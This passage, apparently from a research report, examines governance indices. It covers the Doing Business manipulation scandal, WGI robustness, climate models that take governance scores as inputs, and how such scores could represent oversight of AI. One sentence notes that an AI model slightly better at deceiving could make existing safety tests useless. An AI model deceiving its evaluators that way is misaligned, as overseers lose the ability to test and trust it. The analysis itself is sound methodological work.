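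The investigators concluded that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business, had pressured the team. They found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators found the evidence that he had one more credible. They also held him responsible for the changes to the 2020 edition, when he was in charge of the team, and found no sign that the president's office was involved in that case. He did not believe Azerbaijan's reforms were real and defended the decision to withhold credit for them.

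Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2019, said in a statement that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (IMF, 2021). The IMF's 24-member executive board reviewed the case and expressed full confidence in her, according to *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021). However, the board concluded only that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" an improper role, as quoted in *Statement By The IMF On Its Review* (Taktakishvili, 2021). Georgieva's responsibility therefore remains in dispute, but the World Bank's corrections establish that the data were wrong.

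#### Why the checks failed

The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, describes how the ranking could be altered. The auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine reported pressure to manipulate data, and eight of them said they had done so. They had not complained earlier because they feared retaliation.

The team's formal process required three people to check each set of data. Compliance improved from 63% for the first draft of the 2018 edition to almost 100% for the first draft of the 2020 edition, but five of the nine irregular changes went through all three checks. The process could catch an analyst's typing error, but it offered little protection against changes ordered by superiors. Eleven people could also unlock data that colleagues had already approved, and the system kept no record when they did.

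Nine known changes are few in a report that used about 490,000 data points a year. An economist comparing all 190 economies would have got almost the same results from the corrected data, but someone studying China's reforms in 2017 would have missed a fall of seven places. Nine is a minimum, since the count came from staff who chose to speak up.

### From Doing Business to B-READY

The external reviewers had recommended keeping the data but dropping the overall score and ranking, which they thought invited interference. On 16 September 2021, the World Bank (2021) discontinued the whole report and promised a new approach. The report's successor, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies.

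B-READY covers ten topics, including labour, taxation and market competition, and divides each into three parts: the quality of the regulations, the public services that support them, and how well the system works in practice. Experts supply most of the information on laws and services, while surveys of real firms supply much of the information on practice. The surveys address an old complaint that Doing Business described an imaginary company in a country where everyone followed the law. B-READY awards points for benefits to society as well as convenience to firms, so a strict rule that protects workers or customers can raise a country's score.

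B-READY has no overall ranking, but it publishes scores for each topic and each of the three parts, which journalists can average themselves. The World Bank also publishes the detailed data and calculations, so outsiders can more easily notice an unexplained change if they have something to compare it with. If a manager altered an answer before the Bank first published it, outsiders could reproduce the calculation exactly and still get the wrong score.

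### Could the same thing happen to the WGI?

The WGI are harder to alter in the way that staff altered Doing Business. Most of their sources belong to other organisations, so World Bank staff cannot edit data such as Gallup's interviews. Decisions about the method also apply to every country, so a WGI manager who dropped a source to help one government would change many other scores too. The same problem ruled out counting only the better Chinese city in Doing Business.

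Combining sources limits the effect of altering any one of them. In the invented country with three sources, source B has a weight of 0.25, so raising its signal by 0.4 would raise the estimate by 0.1. That is about 1.7 points on the 0–100 scale, where the published margin is about ±10 points. A careful reader would ignore a change of that size, but the Millennium Challenge Corporation has long required countries to score above the median of their income group on control of corruption. For a country just below that line, 1.7 points could bring a great deal of aid.

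The WGI's weakest point is probably the CPIA, the World Bank's rating of poorer borrowers. The economists who produce it have to work with the governments they rate, and both sides have a stake in the result because lending depends on it. The bank's staff faced a similar conflict with Doing Business, because the bank sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, on how to improve their results. China and Saudi Arabia are too rich to have a CPIA rating that counts towards the WGI, so it is mainly poorer countries that could influence the WGI this way.

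Pressure on outside sources would be harder for the World Bank to detect. A government could threaten a survey company's permit or let local managers know which answers it expects. Outsiders could not easily spot an odd change in a commercial rater's unpublished answers. The World Bank could reduce the risk by having outside auditors compare a random sample of the WGI's inputs with the producers' original files and by publishing the reasons for any large change in a CPIA rating.

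## Modelling studies: governance scores as inputs to oversight models

Forecasting whether oversight will keep pace with a technology requires a numerical measure of institutional quality. WGI scores are convenient because they cover nearly every country and go back to 1996. Governance scores are best established as model inputs in climate research, where modellers use them to estimate how quickly governments could cut emissions.

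### Governance scores through 2100

Climate researchers use five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) to compare possible futures. Each combines a storyline about the twenty-first century with projections of population, income and education. The storylines described institutions only in words. In SSP1, the "green road", institutions become more effective, while in SSP3, the "rocky road", rivalry between countries leaves them ineffective. In 2020, Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues turned these descriptions into numbers in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*.

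Their score is the average of a country's six WGI estimates, which they rescaled from a range of −2.5 to 2.5 to a range of 0 to 1. With data on 173 countries for 1995–2015, they estimated the equation

governance = β₁ ln(income) + β₂ (education) + β₃ (gender gap) + country effect + year effect + error

Income is GDP per person, education is the share of people who studied beyond secondary school, and the gender gap is the difference between men's and women's average years of schooling. The country effect covers whatever stays the same in a country throughout the period, such as parts of its culture, and the year effect covers changes common to all countries. The researchers chose these drivers partly because of modernisation theory, the view that economic and educational development improves the rule of law, and partly because the SSPs already included projections for them. They projected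 each country's score by putting its figures from each pathway into the equation.

They also assumed that the country effects would gradually converge, at a speed that fits each storyline. The table shows the results for three pathways. "Weak" governance means a score below the 2015 median.

| Pathway | Year by which country effects converge | People in weakly governed countries in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
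| SSP1, green road | 2130 | Very few |
| SSP2, middle of the road | 2250 | About 1.5 billion |
| SSP3, rocky road | Never | About 3 billion |

Part of the difference between the pathways therefore comes from the assumed speed of convergence rather than the data. The choice of pathway hardly matters for Germany or Japan, which score highly in all of them, but for countries such as Somalia and Nigeria it determines whether the projection is stagnation or a threefold improvement.

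No country gets worse on the social and economic measures that drive the projections, even in the "rocky road" scenario. Andrijevic and colleagues contrast this with Syria, where stability collapsed within a few years. In a later summary, Andrijevic (2023) warned that the projections could be too optimistic because the SSPs leave out rapid deterioration. This is a serious gap for studying constraints on power, since a government can undo decades of progress in a month by dismissing its judges.

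Until the 2025 revision, the WGI data showed only a country's position relative to others, so the equation describes how that position changes when a country develops faster than the rest of the world. Under SSP1, however, almost every country improves at once, which those data could not have shown. In the revised WGI, Jiang and colleagues found no clear worldwide trend in the rule of law or control of corruption since 1996, although the world became much richer and better educated. This is fairly strong evidence against expecting development alone to improve these two dimensions everywhere.

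### Limits on how fast countries can cut emissions

Integrated assessment models simulate the economy, energy system and emissions together, and modellers often use them to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. This may require rapid emissions cuts in countries whose governments struggle even to collect taxes.

Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021), in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, looked for such mismatches in the scenarios behind a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They assessed how realistic each scenario was using 24 indicators, which covered physical resources, technology, costs, public behaviour and institutions. For institutions, they compared each region's projected governance score with the emission cuts the scenario required there. They rated a region as a high concern if its score was below 0.6 and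 its emissions per person had to fall by more than 20% in a decade.

Among scenarios that limited warming to 1.5°C, institutions raised more concern than any other dimension. This concern was modest in the rich OECD countries and much greater in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and the group of countries that includes Russia. The exact results depend on the threshold. A score of 0.6 corresponds to 0.5 on the original WGI scale, and a margin of error of ±0.58 on that scale becomes ±0.12 on this one. It is therefore often unclear whether a country is above or below the threshold. Brutschin and colleagues published an interactive tool that lets users try other thresholds.

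They also tried separate WGI dimensions, found that these added nothing for their purpose, and used the average. This fits Langbein and Knack's view that the dimensions differ little. But government effectiveness was the dimension most closely related to countries' environmental performance, which suggests that the model mainly needed a measure of state capacity. A model of whether anyone can stop a government or a company would also need a measure of constraints, and an average could hide a country's lack of them.

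#### Building the limits into the models

In 2024, Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues, in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, built governance into the models instead of using it to check the results afterwards. They ran up to 20 scenarios in eight integrated assessment models. Each region's projected government effectiveness limited its carbon price, which represented all climate policies, and how fast its emissions could fall each year. They also based these limits on how quickly countries had cut sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant.

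Without institutional limits, the most ambitious scenarios had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C. With them, the chance fell to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model and the assumptions. Limits on technology had a smaller effect. If governance scores stayed at their 2020 levels, and technology and energy demand also developed unfavourably, the modelled chance of staying below 2°C was only 30–50%.

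Under these limits, regions with the most effective governments also had to make up for slower cuts elsewhere. In most models, they needed carbon prices two to three times as high to keep total emissions the same. Adding limits on technology raised this to three to four times.

A governance score is easier to defend as a ceiling than as a forecast, because a ceiling allows for an effective government that chooses not to act. It also allows for a weak regulator in a highly rated country, such as Iceland's bank supervisor or Japan's nuclear regulator. An excellent agency in a poorly rated country would be evidence against the ceiling, such as the stronger of the Brazilian agencies whose capacity researchers have measured. Bertram and colleagues would also miss a well-governed country in a poorly governed region, because they used population-weighted regional averages.

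The practice has spread beyond emissions. In *Data and literature repository for "Climate Futures are Political Futures"*, Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues list studies that apply projections of governance and other political conditions to armed conflict, poverty and diplomacy.

### When growth improves governance by assumption

The projected scores depend on income, so a model that uses them cannot also test whether richer countries govern better. If β₁ is positive, a country that grows faster always gets a higher score, whatever its government does with the money. Andrijevic and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that income causes good governance. They aimed to make governance consistent with the rest of each pathway. Later users may wrongly treat the projected scores as independent evidence.

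The problem would be worse in a model of AI, because AI may itself speed up growth. If such a model used the equation with a hypothetical β₁ of 0.05, income growth of 2% a year would raise the governance score over ten years by 0.05 × 10 × ln(1.02), or about 0.01. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the score would rise by 0.05 × 10 × ln(1.10), or about 0.05. Faster progress in AI would therefore make oversight of AI appear to improve almost five times as much. In reality, the extra income might go to a few AI companies and make them harder to constrain.

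The scenarios also leave out feedback in the other direction. According to a brief by IIASA, an Austrian research institute where several of these researchers work, governance levels are the same in all scenarios that use a given SSP. Severe climate damage therefore cannot weaken a government in these scenarios, nor can a successful climate policy strengthen one. An AI model built the same way could not show companies using their growing wealth to weaken regulators.

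Circularity can also make a score look better validated than it is. Andrijevic and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between their governance score and an index of countries' readiness to adapt to climate change, and use the score to project readiness. But governance is a component of the readiness index, so some of the correlation is automatic.

Researchers can run their model with and without the assumed improvement, as Bertram and colleagues did with their frozen scores, to show whether a conclusion depends on governance improving with income. It would be better to project governance from factors other than growth, such as the age and design of a country's courts, but nobody has shown that these factors predict it well.

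### A contest between state and society

The climate projections assume that income and education affect governance in the same way everywhere. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) develops a theory in which the same change can strengthen one state and weaken another.

Their model has two players. The elite controls the state and builds its capacity, s. Society builds its own capacity, x, meaning its ability to organise and act together. Both run from 0 to 1. At each moment, the players choose how much to invest, while a fixed amount of capacity, δ, wears away:

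change in capacity = investment − δ

They then compete for the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if

s ≥ x + σ

where σ is luck, which is usually close to zero. Investment pays best when the two sides are evenly matched, because a little more capacity could then decide the contest. Suppose luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. If s and x are equal, an extra 0.01 of capacity raises a player's chance of winning by about 1.3 percentage points. If one side is ahead by 0.6, the same investment adds only about 0.2 points for either side. The stronger side doesn't need it, and the weaker side would probably lose anyway.

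In the model, capacity is also harder to add below a certain threshold. A country's first tax office, for example, needs trained staff and records before it can collect much. A side that falls far behind therefore tends to give up.

Together, these assumptions produce three stable outcomes:

- In an inclusive state, both sides keep competing until s and x reach 1.
- In a despotic state, society's capacity falls to 0 and the state's settles somewhere below 1.
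- In a weak state, the state's capacity falls to 0 and society's settles somewhere below 1.

The inclusive state ends up with more capacity than the despotic one because an elite with no serious rival has less reason to invest. This contradicts the idea that countries need to build a strong state first and can add accountability later.

The starting point also determines the effect of a shock, such as a military threat that makes the elite strengthen the state. Where society was dominant, the shock may create a balance and lead both the state and society to grow stronger, as Acemoglu and Robinson think happened in Switzerland. Where the two were already balanced, it may put the elite too far ahead and lead to despotism, as in Prussia. In Montenegro, the state was so weak that similar pressures did not change the outcome.

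#### What the model means for governance scores

Predicting where a country is heading requires separate scores for the capacity of the state (s) and of society (x). When s = 0.5 and x = 0.5, both sides have strong reasons to invest, while a country with s = 0.5 and x = 0.1 is more likely to become despotic. The scores would also have to be precise. Near a boundary between outcomes, a small difference in either capacity can send two countries in opposite directions, and that difference could easily be smaller than a governance index's margin of error.

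The theory also leads to a different forecast for China. The climate projections assume that development improves governance, so China's score should rise with its income. Acemoglu and Robinson instead expect the change to an inclusive state to become harder the longer the state dominates. China's score over the coming decades is therefore a useful test of the two approaches.

The model has a large gap as a guide to overseeing companies because it treats the elite and the state as one player, so no company in it can fight a regulator, fund one side or change sides. The capacities also have no natural units. Songhori tries to supply them with scores from language models, but those models may have learned the answers from Acemoglu and Robinson's own book. The three historical cases show that the theory can explain different outcomes, but they are weak evidence that it could have predicted them.

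### Measuring oversight in months

Researchers can also measure how long institutions take to respond. *Clarifying and strengthening the role of law and governance* (Triyanti, Du and colleagues, 2023) argues that climate scenarios should assess how flexible and adaptable legal systems are. A WGI score contains little direct information about this adaptability, since a country can have excellent laws that take ten years to change.

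Shaoshan Liu has proposed a way to measure such delays for robots that run on general AI models. The idea that technology outpaces the law is much older, as Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, acknowledges. The new part is a division into three lags, each with a start and an end:

- Observational lag runs from a change in how firms use robots to reliable data about it.
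- Institutional lag runs from a verified warning to a substantive response, such as a new legal duty or a formal regulatory review.
- Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or jobs to the arrival of support for the affected workers or regions.

Suppose warehouses start using robots to move goods. If the change appears in official data after nine months and the labour ministry opens a review six months later, the observational lag is nine months and the institutional lag is six. The change might never appear in employment statistics, because the workers could keep their jobs while their tasks and hours changed. Liu therefore wants large users of robots to report which tasks the machines take over.

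A short lag can still be misleading. If companies report only a third of their robots, a ministry may respond quickly to those and miss the rest, so Liu would publish the share of robots covered alongside the lag. The proposal also includes automatic triggers. A review might begin, for example, if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. These thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has tested whether they would catch real problems without too many false alarms.

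Deciding when a lag ends is harder. Statements and early consultations do not count as the end, but a formal review does, so a regulator could end its measured lag by opening a review that it never finishes. New laws raise a similar problem. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, but after the 2026 amendments, the duties for one large group of high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. The measured lag is about three and a half years longer if it ends when those duties apply than if it ends when the law passes.

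Average response times also need to account for unfinished cases. If a regulator answered five warnings within six months and has ignored five others for three years, the average for completed cases alone would be six months or less. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they have standard methods for including those patients.

Still, delays have an advantage that governance scores lack. Time has a true zero, and researchers can compare it directly with the speed of a technology. If capability doubles every T months and oversight takes D months to respond, then

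growth in capability before the response = 2^(D/T)

If capability doubles every six months, it grows eightfold during an 18-month delay and about 2.8-fold during a nine-month delay.

### Attempts to model the gap for AI

A limited search found no published model of AI oversight that uses WGI scores directly as inputs. The closest study is Niu's analysis of publicly recorded AI failures, which compares each of ten rich democracies with itself over time and uses the United Nations' scores for digital government. It uses the WGI only indirectly, through the Oxford Insights readiness index in some additional tests.

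In the main result, a rise of 0.1 in a country's score for online public services was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of any recorded AI failure the following year. The estimate is imprecise and just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. A different statistical method gave a significant result, but it could use data from only six of the ten countries. A model that used this score to represent safety would rest on weak evidence, especially since well-run administrations may keep more failures out of the news.

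A more theoretical paper from October, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), defines the gap between AI capability and people's ability to control it as

gap = capability − control

As the paper points out, the gap widens by definition whenever capability grows faster than control, so the definition is not evidence that this is happening. Subtracting control from capability also makes sense only if both are measured on fixed scales with the same units. No governance index meets that condition, and relabelling the scales would not fix this.

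#### Ratios that depend on the zero

Suppose two countries have WGI estimates of 1.0 and 0.5. The first seems to have twice as much governance as the second. Now convert both to the 0–100 scale, using invented benchmark countries at −3 and 3. The scores become

(1.0 + 3)/6 × 100 = 66.7 and (0.5 + 3)/6 × 100 = 58.3

The ratio falls from 2 to 1.14, although the countries have not changed. Both versions are correct, but neither ratio is meaningful, because the zero point is set by convention.

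The threefold improvement projected for some countries has the same problem. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 on the climate researchers' scale is a tripling. On the 0–100 scale with benchmarks at −3 and 3, the same rise is from 16.7 to 33.3, which is a doubling. On the original WGI scale it is from −2 to −1, where a ratio is meaningless. The only ratios that stay the same across all three scales are those between differences in scores.

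#### An index that barely affects the result

The comparison with technology is even less informative. If AI capability doubles every six months for five years, it doubles ten times and grows 1,024-fold. Over the same period, a country's governance score might rise from 60 to 62, or about 3%, a change too small for the WGI to detect reliably. The table shows the ratio a modeller would get by dividing capability by the governance score, with the starting ratio set to 1.

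| Governance score after five years | Growth in the score | Capability relative to governance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (no change) | None | 1,024 |
| 62 | 3% | 991 |
| 80 | 33% | 768 |
| 100 (the maximum) | 67% | 614 |

Even a perfect score would leave the ratio at 614. Raising the score from 60 to 100 would offset only about four and a half months of progress in AI, and raising it from 60 to 62 would offset about nine days. Subtracting the score from capability, instead of dividing capability by the score, would give much the same result.

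The result follows from comparing a quantity that can grow without limit with one that stops at 100, so it does not show that good institutions hardly matter. If the modeller measured AI capability by the percentage of test questions answered correctly, capability could never exceed 100 either, and governance might seem to keep up easily. In both cases, the choice of scale determines the answer without any evidence about how regulators work.

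### Capability scores are proxies too

The result depends heavily on the assumed six-month doubling time. With a three-month doubling time, capability would grow about a million-fold in five years. Nor could any single growth rate describe everything a regulator has to oversee. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI's abilities need not all advance equally, and that a better model does not automatically get wider permissions, become more reliable or have more influence in the world.

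An AI model may improve quickly at tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results, and more slowly at work where the goal is vague or disputed. A company could double a model's ability to write software without making the model any harder for a hospital regulator to supervise. By contrast, a small improvement in a model's ability to deceive could make existing safety tests useless while barely changing its average score.

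Capability measures therefore need the same checks as governance indices. Researchers should ask which tasks a measure covers, who chose them and whether the results predict the outcomes that matter. For a model of oversight, the most relevant measure would be how much harder a system is to test, correct or stop than its predecessor. An average score on mathematics and programming problems is only a distant proxy for that.

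### Three roles for a governance index

Whether a governance score is useful in a model depends largely on what it represents there. A modeller could use it to represent the level of oversight, the speed of response or a broad type of future. Each use requires different calibration, meaning evidence that connects the score to the quantity in the model.

| Role in the model | What the score determines | Calibration needed |
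|---|---|---|
| Level of oversight | How many violations regulators detect or stop | Enforcement results from countries with different scores |
| Speed of response | How many months a response takes | Timed cases from countries with different scores, including unfinished ones |
| Scenario label | Whether a scenario has strong or weak institutions | Clear definitions and tests of other plausible values |

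To use a governance score as a level of oversight, a modeller needs to convert it into a measurable quantity. They might find, for example, that regulators detect 20% of serious violations in countries that score 50 and 30% in countries that score 70. The model could then use these detection rates instead of subtracting a governance score from a capability score. Bertram and colleagues did something similar when they used past cuts in sulphur dioxide to set their ceilings. There are still too few enforcement cases to do this for AI.

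Evidence from an older technology might not carry over either. Rost found less strain in the well-established US regulation of medical devices than in AI companies' voluntary commitments, which suggests that good institutions can make up for some of the difficulty of overseeing capable systems. But Rost also suspects that institutions may no longer be able to do this above some level of capability. The effect of a given governance score would then shrink as AI advanced, and a detection rate from 2020 could be far too high for 2030.

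Institutions and technology are easier to combine in one model when the governance score represents speed of response, because response and technological growth both take place over time. Suppose that a country with a score of 60 takes 21 months to respond to a new danger, and that every extra 10 points shortens the delay by three months. If capability doubles every six months, it grows 11-fold before the country responds. At a score of 80, the delay is 15 months and capability grows less than sixfold. The index has a substantial effect here, even though the numbers for capability are the same as before.

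It is uncertain whether higher governance scores predict faster or slower government responses. An effective civil service should speed up a response, but independent courts and additional veto players may slow it down by letting companies challenge an order. A country could therefore have a high average score and long delays. The modeller would need separate scores for capacity and constraints, and a set of timed cases such as product recalls, bank closures and emergency orders. The cases should involve companies of different sizes, because a regulator that can close a small bank in a weekend may take years to act against a large one.

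Using a governance score to label scenarios requires the weakest assumptions about the score. A modeller might combine fast or slow progress in AI with strong or weak institutions, which gives four scenarios, and use the score only to decide which countries count as strong. The difference between 60 and 62 then has no effect unless the dividing line falls between them. The modeller still has to define "strong", for example as having a regulator that can suspend a product within three months, and check that highly rated countries fit the definition. A scenario in which strong institutions become weak is also worth including, since the climate pathways left that out.
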